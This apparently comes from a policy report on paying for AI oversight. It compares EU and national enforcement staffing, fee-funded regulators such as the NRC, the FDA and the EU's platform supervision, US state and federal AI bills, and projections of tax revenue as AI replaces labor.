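Pay would be the harder problem. A job that costs €101,000 a year pays several times the average Bulgarian salary, and few ministers would want to defend that to teachers and doctors. Ordinary civil-service pay would make the team far cheaper, but its best people could move to Brussels or Berlin without a visa. Like Germany, Bulgaria has to compete with AI companies for specialists, but it also has to compete with Germany.

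Bulgaria might not need 40 people, though. National authorities must tell the Commission and other member states about the measures they take, so if Germany finds a fault in a recruitment tool sold across Europe, Bulgaria can act on the German findings. But Bulgaria still needs some inspectors of its own, who know the language and the local administration, to check systems that only Bulgarian employers or public offices use.

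### Where the EU gets its money

The EU gets most of its revenue from member states' contributions and does not tax wages. The largest contribution is proportional to gross national income, the total income of a country's residents and companies. Two smaller ones are based on value-added tax and on the plastic packaging that countries do not recycle. Customs duties provide much of the rest. The EU may not plan a deficit, so the income-based contribution rises or falls to balance the budget.

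A fall in the labor share would therefore not directly reduce the EU's revenue. If wages fell and domestic profits rose by the same amount, national income would not change, and neither would member states' contributions. But national treasuries would have to pay those contributions from a weaker tax base, and they would probably press for a smaller EU budget.

The EU's long-term budget framework sets spending ceilings, typically for seven years, and annual budgets must stay within them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The office therefore has no guaranteed sum, and the governments and Parliament can decide each year what counts as adequate.

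### The 2028–2034 budget

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, with a large increase for digital programmes. The proposal also seeks 2,500 more staff for EU institutions and cites a shortage of experts in IT security and AI, according to Heise's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. If the AI Office received 120 of those posts, it could reach Pour Demain's target. The 120 posts would cost about €85 million over seven years, or 0.004 percent of the proposed budget. But the office would have to compete for them with every other department that is short of specialists.

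The Commission also proposed new sources of revenue, including a yearly charge on companies with a turnover above €100 million, which it expected to raise about €6.8 billion a year. The charge would rise in steps from €100,000 to €750,000 for companies with a turnover of €750 million or more. Companies could not avoid it by profit shifting, because it depends on turnover. However, it would capture almost none of the gains from AI, since a company whose turnover grew from €1 billion to €100 billion would still pay €750,000.

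The Commission has since estimated what taxes on cryptocurrencies, online gambling and the digital sector could raise for the EU budget, Agence Europe reported in May 2026. Revenue from a digital tax could grow with AI companies' sales, depending on the tax's design, but the tax might provoke US tariffs. Every member government must agree to any new source of EU revenue, and every country must ratify it, so one state can block it.

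Neither tax would necessarily help the AI Office. The money would go into the general budget, where it could instead reduce national contributions or repay EU debt. The office also needs so little money that its funding should not have to wait until this argument is settled. The 120 extra staff would cost less than 0.2 percent of what the corporate charge alone might raise.

### Central or national enforcement

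The Commission argued for giving the AI Office more work partly because member states were struggling to find specialists. The argument is convincing for frontier models. If each of the 27 states hired ten people who could test such models, they would need 270 in total, more than six times the AI Office's whole safety unit. They would recruit from the same small group of candidates and then run many of the same tests. A single office also spares companies from conflicting decisions, and it can compare evidence from a model with evidence from the products built on it.

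Governments were less sure, and during the negotiations they sought tighter limits on the office's new powers, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports. Some of their concerns were about national control. A practical objection is that most AI systems remain outside the office's reach, so a larger team in Brussels will not inspect them. These include many systems that can cause someone to lose or be denied a job, a loan or a school place.

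That gap matters now, even though the high-risk rules are more than a year away. Bans on certain uses of AI already apply, and so do rules on labeling deepfakes and telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office and national authorities had begun enforcing the Act together on August 2. A country that has appointed no authority cannot do its share. The Commission can take such a country to court, but a lawsuit is slow, and a government can end it by naming an existing regulator and giving it no new staff.

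The AI Office also depends on national authorities. It may need them to call in the police when a company obstructs an inspection, and in some countries it must ask a national court for permission to enter. If a national authority suspects a violation by a company the office supervises, it can ask the office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will. A country without a working authority is unlikely to send such requests, so the office may hear least about harm where supervision is weakest.

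The stronger case is for testing models centrally and leaving everything else to modest national teams. Inspecting a recruitment tool takes lawyers, statisticians and people who know employment law, and governments can hire them more easily than frontier-model researchers. Centralization saves scarce experts only if states use the resources it frees to build these teams. The Omnibus gives them until December 2027 before the main high-risk rules apply, but it does not require them to spend more.

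## Regulators paid for by the firms they oversee

Regulators of nuclear power and medicines get most of their money from the firms they supervise. A supervisory fee could fund AI oversight in the same way, even in a country where tax revenue is stagnating. The leading AI developers could afford it. A regulator costing $1 billion a year would take less than 2 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in spring 2026. But legislatures usually decide how much a fee-funded regulator may spend, and firms may expect something in return for paying.

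### What a full regulator costs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors and other users of radioactive material. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was nearly a hundred times CAISI's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a drug program that decides whether companies may sell a medicine and watches for problems afterwards. That program costs more than twice as much as the NRC.

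| | NRC, fiscal 2026 | FDA drug program, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $971.5 million | $2.4 billion |
| Staff | 2,802 | 6,000 in its main center, before layoffs in 2025 |
| Share paid by fees | 84 percent | Two thirds |

The NRC spends about $347,000 per post, including buildings and contractors. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 290 people and $1 billion for about 2,900. An AI regulator would probably employ fewer because it would also have to buy computing power, but it would have fewer firms to watch. The United States has more than 90 operating reactors but only about five frontier AI labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). $100 million therefore looks like a more realistic starting budget than $1 billion, unless the regulator also had to police how thousands of other companies use AI.

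### How the NRC sets its fees

By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from fees, apart from certain activities that taxpayers fund. In *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the NRC subtracts $152.6 million from its budget for these activities, such as homeland security work and fee exemptions for universities. After small billing adjustments, this leaves $818.8 million to collect.

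The NRC charges individual firms for work it does for them, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a site. It expected these charges to raise $188.2 million in 2026. Annual fees on license holders supply the remaining $630.6 million. The annual fee for an operating reactor is $5.55 million, or $5.88 million with the charge for spent fuel storage and decommissioning, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

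The NRC's hourly rate for individual work rose from $318 to $337. The rate covers overheads as well as salaries, and the NRC assumes that each employee in this kind of work spends 1,481 hours a year on it, so the rate recovers about $499,000 per employee. It rose mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer of these employees, largely because of resignations, and had to spread its overheads over those who remained. Firms can therefore pay more per hour even when the regulator loses staff.

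### How the FDA sets its fees

The FDA's drug fees began with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies wanted faster reviews and accepted fees in exchange for more reviewers and targets for review times. FDA officials renegotiate the targets with the industry every five years, and Congress then renews the fees.

The law sets a total for the FDA to collect in fees, which the agency adjusts each year for inflation and expected workload. Application fees must raise 20 percent of the total, and yearly fees on approved products must raise the other 80 percent. The FDA sets each fee by dividing its share of the total by the number of payments it expects. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, and about $442,000 a year for each approved product. A company owes the application fee on submission, whether or not the FDA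 approves the drug. A small company can have the fee for its first application waived.

### Who controls the money

Neither agency can raise its fees and spend the proceeds without approval from Congress. Congress appropriates the NRC's whole budget each year, and the fees reimburse the Treasury for most of it. The FDA can carry unspent fees into later years, but it can collect and spend only what appropriation laws allow. When federal funding lapsed in October 2025, the FDA kept reviewing drugs whose makers had already paid, but could not accept new applications that required a fee. Its authority to charge the fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

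Fee funding has not protected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from cuts. Its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $892.3 million for fiscal 2027, 8.1 percent less than the year before, and 196 fewer posts. Staffing would fall 18.2 percent below its 2018 level. License holders pay most of the budget and would receive most of the $79 million saving, so a shortage of tax revenue cannot explain the cut.

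### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms on illegal content and other harms, makes the largest services pay for their own supervision. The fee applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services and collects the fees, which it can spend only on that supervision.

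Each year the Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the services, mainly in proportion to their users. No company has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income (its profit after tax) for the previous year. Storyboard18's *Meta and TikTok win EU legal battle over Digital Services Act fee* mistakenly gives this ceiling as the fee itself. A company that made a loss pays nothing, and profitable companies make up the difference.

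Suppose supervision costs €30 million and three companies, A, B and C, have equal numbers of users, so each starts with a €10 million share. Company A made a loss and pays nothing. Company B earned €10 billion, so its payment is capped at €5 million. Company C earned €60 billion, so its payment is capped at €30 million, and it pays the remaining €25 million.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023 in the EU's General Court. They complained, among other things, that the method for calculating the fees burdened profitable firms while exempting loss-making platforms with many users, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). The sums were small for companies this size. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is about 0.02 percent of its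 profit that year.

In September 2025 the court annulled the Commission's decisions on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions to each company, but should have done so in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court found no error in the obligation to pay. It kept the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). Without an appeal, that period would have ended in about November 2026. The judges did not decide whether the Commission's counting method is fair (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025).

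The Commission said the ruling required only a formal correction. It planned to adopt the method in a delegated act and then issue new fee decisions. Anyone designing an AI fee could avoid this problem by writing the formula into the law itself, since companies with large legal departments will look for procedural mistakes.

A ceiling based on net income would also suit AI badly. To raise $100 million at 0.05 percent, a regulator would need to supervise firms with a combined net income of at least $200 billion. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion. OpenAI has been losing billions of dollars a year and would pay nothing while those losses continued, however dangerous its models were. Revenue is a better basis because a fast-growing company has plenty of it long before it makes a profit.

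### Whether fees weaken drug safety

Critics of fees argue that a regulator may come to treat fee-paying firms as customers. Drug regulation is the best place to test this, since the FDA has relied on industry fees for more than 30 years.

Companies got the faster reviews they wanted. In *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.10 percent in the eight years before the fees to 3.47 percent in the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

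The deadlines that came with the fees are a more serious concern. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. In the original analysis, drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious. Both estimates were very uncertain, with the first ranging from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but kept their main conclusion.

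Later research supports them. Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that safety problems after approval were nearly twice as frequent among those approved close to a deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would explain part of the pattern. However, Carpenter and three other colleagues (2012) argued that drugs approved just after their deadlines should be at least as difficult as those approved just before, and they still found more problems among the drugs approved just before.

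Speed alone does not seem to cause the safety problems. Downing and colleagues found less than half as many among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because these included the easiest cases. In a 2003 study, Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues found that reviews became faster because the FDA had more staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. This suggests that the main danger comes from the deadlines, which a legislature can leave out when it creates a fee.

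Faster reviews also have benefits. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the fees, by bringing drugs to patients sooner, saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. The argument for speed is weaker in AI testing than in drug review. A patient with a fatal disease may die waiting for a drug, whereas most users of a delayed AI model can keep using the previous one. A dangerous model may also harm people who never chose to use it, and if its developer has published it for anyone to download, no regulator can withdraw it.

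### Safeguards

Many features of the American fees already protect the regulators. The fees are compulsory, and most of the money arrives whether or not the agency approves anything. Taxpayers fund some work that license holders have little reason to support.

When the FDA began charging drug companies fees, it could spend them only on reviewing applications, not on tracking the safety of drugs already on sale. Congress loosened this restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. An AI regulator that could spend its fees only on testing models before release would have no fee money for monitoring them afterward, and could struggle to pay for an investigation after an accident.

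The NRC has recently moved in a riskier direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them with caps on fees. The caps took effect in August 2026, and the deadlines are to follow in a separate rule. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC cannot charge the applicant for more hours, so other license holders or taxpayers will presumably have to cover any further cost. The caps will give managers a financial reason to finish quickly, which the FDA's deadlines never did.

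For AI, another weakness is that few companies would be paying. If two companies supply most of a regulator's income, either can seriously damage its finances by suing over its bill or leaving the market. A reserve worth a year's spending would help, as would a rule that divides any missing share among the other firms. The legislature, rather than the regulator and the companies, should set the total amount charged.

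Tax-funded regulators have problems with independence too. Taxes pay for the American testing center, for example, and its staff now report informally to the White House. Charging companies a fee might make a regulator rely slightly less on politicians and slightly more on those companies. Which is worse depends on whether the government in power wants strict oversight.

### New York's RAISE Act

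New York already has a law that charges AI developers for their oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a bill in 2026 that substantially rewrote it. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which funds itself largely through charges on banks and insurers.

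The fee applies to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars such a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The shares must be "pro rata", but the clause sets no ceiling on them and does not specify whether they depend on revenue, the number of models or something else.

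If the office costs $5 million a year and five developers share the bill equally, each pays $1 million. A developer that refused to pay would gain little, because the office can impose a penalty equal to the sum owed. The penalty for failing to file a disclosure is much weaker, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A company with revenue in the billions would hardly notice that amount, though it might care more about openly breaking the law.

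The fee is sound, but the office it funds has a modest job. The office will review incident reports, write rules and, from 2028, publish an annual report. The law does not set it up to test models, so New York's example will show only that developers can pay for limited oversight.

### The federal bills

The three main federal proposals would give the government more power than New York has, but their funding is much less settled. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and would license private organizations to check developers' safety work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the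 forum LessWrong, notes that the July version authorized no money for this work and gave the office no special power to hire experts. The office could charge fees for handling developers' disclosure statements, but little else.

An earlier draft by Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized far more money for CAISI, at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Fees from licensing the private organizations would have added to that, Roll Call reported. The two versions show that Congress can write a strong mandate and drop the money for it between drafts.

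Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version. In December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and two Democrats and a Republican in the House published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers and timing of all three but gives no budget or fee for any of them.

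The bills would cost the government very different amounts. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, so the government would have to employ many of the scarcest and most expensive specialists. MONITOR and FRONTIER would cost the government less because they would leave most testing to private organizations, which developers would presumably pay directly. But MONITOR would still require official approval before each release, and somebody in the government must be able to tell a good test report from a bad one.

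What the law says happens when a regulator misses a deadline matters as much as the regulator's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would let a developer release its model if the government's evaluator, CAISI, missed a deadline, and concluded that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Under such a rule, an understaffed regulator would let models be released without a finished evaluation, so companies would have a reason to keep it understaffed. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, which gave drug companies a reason in 1992 to want the agency well funded. AI companies would have the same reason if their models needed approval before release.

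### An evaluation clearinghouse

Private testing avoids the need for a large public budget but creates a conflict of interest when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that reports serious problems may lose its client to a more lenient rival. This conflict is now a practical concern because, according to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

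The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would assign accredited auditors to AI companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the auditors. The paper argues that government-supervised private auditors are needed partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

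A field experiment in Gujarat, India, supports assigning auditors to firms. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed the assignment, pay and checks together, so assignment alone might achieve less. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

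The main weakness of the clearinghouse is that companies could choose not to join. Careful developers might opt in because a credible audit helps them win customers, but careless ones would stay out to save the fee. A large payer could also leave after a harsh report, reducing the auditors' income just after they had found problems. A British lab faces a similar risk if an AI company stops donating model credits. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory for every developer above a certain size while still having auditors assigned independently.

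### What rate AI developers would pay

AI developers would have to pay a rate equal to the regulator's budget divided by the revenue that the fee covers. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI said its revenue was $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. In April, Anthropic put its annualized revenue above $30 billion. Together these come to about $54 billion, and growth since then would lower the rates below. The third row adds the entire 2025 revenue of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, most of which comes from advertising.

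| Revenue covered by the fee | Total | Rate for a $100 million regulator | Rate for a $1 billion regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, spring 2026 | $54 billion | 0.19 percent | 1.9 percent |
| The same two companies, if revenue doubled | $108 billion | 0.09 percent | 0.93 percent |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, all revenue | $658 billion | 0.015 percent | 0.15 percent |

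If the companies passed the whole fee on to their customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about 4 cents to fund the smaller regulator, or 37 cents to fund the larger one. For comparison, a typical large reactor produces about 8 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $400 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Its annual NRC fee is about 1.4 percent of that, so even with the $1 billion regulator, AI developers would not pay a much larger share of their revenue than nuclear operators already do.

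The definition of revenue would matter more to the companies than the rate. Under the widest definition in the table, Alphabet would pay about 61 percent of the total, mostly because of its advertising revenue. A fee on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but the regulator would need accountants to work out how much of Google's search income depends on its AI models. A fee on the computing power used in training might be simpler and would be closer to what makes a frontier model risky, but it would give developers a reason to understate how much they use.

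Several governments can charge the same company. If the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan each collected $100 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, the combined rate would be about 0.74 percent. A fee that covers a fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue in a smaller country. If AI developers sell $50 million a year in a country, a $5 million regulator would take a tenth of that revenue, and some developers might stop selling there rather than pay. Such a country could share a regulator with its neighbors, or charge less and cover the rest from taxes.

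## Projections of US federal revenue as AI replaces labor

CAISSI charges no supervisory fee, so its funding depends on federal tax revenue and what Congress agrees to spend. One projection has AI raising federal revenue by up to $216 billion a year by 2030, while another has it causing losses that only a much higher corporate tax rate could make up. The projections differ mainly in how fast the economy grows, what kind of income replaces lost wages and how heavily the government taxes that income. Revenue rises in most scenarios in which AI speeds up growth, but it tends to rise more slowly than the economy if labor's share of income falls. Interest, pensions and health care also have first claim on federal revenue.

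### Labor taxes when the labor share falls

Revenue from a tax on labor, as a share of output, equals the average tax rate times labor's share of output. If the average rate is 30 percent, the tax raises 18 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, but only 6 percent when the labor share is 20 percent.

A higher labor tax rate can make up only part of the lost revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most a labor tax could raise if people work less as the rate goes up. They express this response as an elasticity, *e*, where a value of 0.5 means that a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5 percent. If labor's share of output is *s*, the revenue-maximizing rate is 1/(1 + *es*), which raises *s*/(1 + *es*) of output.

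At an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum revenue from taxing labor falls from 46 to 18 percent of output as the labor share drops from 60 to 20 percent, even though the revenue-maximizing tax rate rises from 77 to 91 percent. No government would want to charge such rates, but under the formula, maximum revenue approaches zero as the labor share does.

If output tripled while the labor share fell from 60 to 20 percent, total wages would not change, and a 30 percent tax on them would raise as many dollars as before. Korinek and Lockwood expect AI that shrinks the labor share this much to increase output greatly too, so labor earnings could rise or fall. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.

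### Consumption, token and compute taxes

Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the first, AI takes over more of the work, but people still own the machines and spend the income. Wages no longer yield much tax, so they recommend that the government mainly tax consumption. A 25 percent tax on purchases takes a fifth of people's purchasing power, since someone with $125 gets $100 worth of goods and pays $25 in tax. The tax applies whether the $125 came from a salary, a dividend or old savings, so it keeps raising revenue as wages shrink. A tax on the ordinary return to capital would also fall on the owners, but it would discourage saving and investment.

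One rough estimate is that replacing all American taxes, including state and local ones, would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. A rate that high would tempt people to evade it, and the federal government has no value-added tax to build on. A sudden increase would also burden retirees who have already paid income tax on their savings.

A token tax is a charge on what AI models produce, measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that AI companies bill for. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final use, so a household would pay the tax on its chatbot subscription, but an accounting firm using the same model for its clients would not. Taxing the firm would discourage it from using AI to become more productive. If businesses buy most AI services, this exemption would leave the tax base too narrow to replace taxes on wages. The tax could still easily pay for a regulator, since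 a 1 percent tax on $10 billion of household spending on AI would raise $100 million a year.

A compute tax falls on computing hardware or its use in production. It would discourage investment during the first stage, so Korinek and Lockwood mostly reserve it for the second, in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they earn. Little of that income would reach people as wages or spending, so the government would have to tax the capital itself. Taking more each year would leave less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4 percent of the capital a year, which is the rate at which people discount the future. Under other plausible assumptions, it is about 11 percent. This stage is hypothetical, so no government could plan a budget around it.

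Some current proposals do not distinguish between household and business use of AI. OpenAI has called for taxes on automated labor and on AI-driven returns to capital, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. A tax on automated labor would fall on businesses, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt in the first stage. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a fund that the AI industry would pay for, possibly through a tax on its profits or revenue.

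In his Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu opposes special taxes on AI. He argues that the corporate income tax already covers AI profits and that countries that adopted new technology slowly have fallen behind. But he agrees with Korinek and Lockwood on the most important change, introducing a value-added tax.

### AI at a monopoly price or at cost

The price AI companies charge affects how much of the displaced wages the government can still tax. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report by the research organization RAND, compares a monopoly price with one that covers only the cost of running the model. It also considers whether displaced workers find new jobs. The report applies these cases to an economy in which AI replaces all human labor and to one in which it displaces 10 percent of workers.

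Under monopoly pricing, most of the displaced wages become company profit. Price and Suresh estimate that the government would have to roughly double the current 21 percent corporate tax rate to tax that profit as heavily as wages. Under at-cost pricing, cheap AI services undercut many existing firms and leave little profit to tax. Prices across the economy could then fall, reducing GDP and revenue in dollars even if the country produced as much as before.

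Falling prices would be especially hard on a government in debt. If prices, wages and revenue all fell by 10 percent, a regulator could hire the same people for 10 percent less, but the Treasury would owe just as much on its existing bonds. The Federal Reserve would try to prevent a fall in prices, since it aims for inflation of about 2 percent. Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal policy to keep total spending from falling.

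The loss would also depend on who lost their jobs. Highly paid office workers pay a large share of income tax, so the government would lose more revenue for each of them replaced than for the average worker. Price and Suresh expect a revenue loss comparable to a recession's even if displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay.

### Faster growth with a lower labor share

In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) of Yale's Budget Lab expect AI to raise revenue, though by less than past booms did. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and labor's share of income falls. Revenue in 2030 is then as much as $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) baseline, which assumes current laws stay in place. In a slow-growth scenario, revenue hardly changes, according to Axios' *Don't count on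 AI to fix America's deficit problem*.

If capital and labor kept their 2026 shares of income, the gain in federal revenue would be about twice as large. The shift of income toward capital therefore costs the government roughly $216 billion a year, as much as the government gains overall.

Revenue would probably also fall relative to GDP. If revenue grows in line with GDP when income shares stay fixed, GDP in the rapid-growth scenario would be about 6.6 percent above its baseline, but revenue would be only 3.3 percent above its own. Revenue would then be about 17.0 percent of GDP, compared with 17.5 percent in the baseline.

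Capital income is taxed less than wages because much of it escapes tax at the shareholder level, not because its top rates are lower. The highest federal income tax rate on wages is 37 percent. A company pays 21 percent on its profit, and a wealthy shareholder who receives the rest as a dividend pays up to 23.8 percent of it. On $100 of profit, the two taxes total up to $39.80. But if the shareholder leaves the profit in the company and never sells the shares, only the company's $21 is paid. Retirement accounts and charities also pay little or no further tax on their investments. Congress could therefore collect much more from AI profits without raising the top rates, by taxing gains sooner and exempting fewer owners.

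The extra $216 billion would cover only a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030. In the best case of the Budget Lab's earlier work, however, productivity grows quickly without mass unemployment and federal debt levels off relative to GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The debt outlook improves less if the government has to support many people who cannot find work.

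### Four scenarios for the federal debt

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) start from CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They add four scenarios for AI's effects, all with faster growth in total factor productivity (the output that a given amount of labor and capital produces).

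| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer people in work | Who receives the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt in 2056, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16 percent | 136 |
| 2. More inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 16 percent | 126 |
| 3. Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth | 16 percent | About 126 |
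| 4. Capital takes the gains | 1 point | 6 percent | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 35 percent | 126 |

In every scenario, debt is lower than CBO projects but higher than it is today. In the second scenario, inequality raises federal revenue because the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households, who pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

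In the fourth scenario, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the second, yet the debt ends up the same because all the extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes at only 15 percent. They estimate a tax rate of about 10 percent on income from new investments that earn just enough to be worthwhile, and 28 percent on income from existing assets and on profits above that level. The 28 percent combines the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective tax of 9 percent on shareholders' gains. They assume half the income is of each kind, which gives an average of 19 percent, and lower that to 15 percent to allow for evasion. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains with capital owners, the rate would be 25.9 percent, and debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP.

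The tax rate depends heavily on the even split between ordinary returns and higher profits. If all the extra income were economic rent, the rate before evasion would be 28 percent, higher than the 25.9 percent that the richest fifth now pay. A shift from wages to monopoly profit might then cost the government little, as long as companies booked the profit in the United States. Price and Suresh are more pessimistic because they think the corporate rate would have to double. Which view is more accurate depends largely on how much tax shareholders pay in addition to what the company pays.

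### How far the labor share would have to fall

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* argues that the tax base is safe because displaced workers will find other jobs, as they did after earlier waves of technology. It estimates that the labor share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a year before federal revenue fell. The drop would have to be that large to offset ordinary growth, which would otherwise raise revenue from $4.7 trillion to about $4.9 trillion the next year.

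The answer is different for taxes on labor alone, which raise the same number of dollars at a constant tax rate if the labor share falls to its old level divided by one plus the GDP growth rate. ITIF uses average GDP growth from 2004 to 2024, about 4.4 percent a year including inflation. Dividing the 57 percent labor share by 1.044 gives 54.6 percent, so a drop of 2.4 percentage points in a year would be enough to keep revenue from these taxes flat.

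ITIF gets a lower figure because it counts growth in all taxes. That growth adds about $200 billion in revenue, while each percentage-point fall in the labor share cuts labor tax revenue by about $49 billion. The share would have to fall slightly more than four points to cancel the gain. ITIF reports five because it lowers the share in whole points.

ITIF's method makes revenue look more fragile in one way, because it assumes that income shifted away from labor is untaxed. If the government taxed that income as profit at 10 percent, the labor share would have to fall to about 47 percent before total revenue dropped.

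But revenue can grow in dollars and still fall behind prices or the economy. The table shows the labor share at which revenue would just hold steady after one year, using ITIF's growth rate and 2 percent inflation.

| Revenue that holds steady | Labor share |
|---|---|
| All federal revenue in dollars, by ITIF's method | About 52 percent |
| Labor taxes in dollars | 54.6 percent |
| Labor taxes after inflation | 55.7 percent |
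| Labor taxes relative to GDP | 57 percent |

Any fall in the labor share reduces labor tax revenue relative to GDP unless Congress raises the rates. ITIF has good historical reasons to doubt a sudden collapse. The US labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, and it declined very little on average. History is a weaker guide if AI can do most of the new jobs in addition to the old ones. A slow decline could also matter eventually. By ITIF's method, total revenue in the tenth year would be lower than at the start only if the labor share had fallen to about 21 percent. For revenue from labor taxes alone, the threshold is about 37 percent.

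Muresianu agrees that faster productivity growth should raise revenue, but he cautions that revenue may not exceed official projections. CBO already assumes productivity growth of 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year, including a small contribution from AI. If AI merely helps the economy reach that rate, it will add no revenue beyond what CBO already expects.

### What makes revenue rise or fall

The example below shows how the main assumptions affect a government's finances. The economy starts with $100 of output and a labor share of 60 percent. The government taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and owes $18 for interest, pensions and health care. The last column shows what remains for everything else, including regulators.

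| Case | Output | Revenue | Revenue relative to output | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $24.00 | 24.0 percent | $6.00 |
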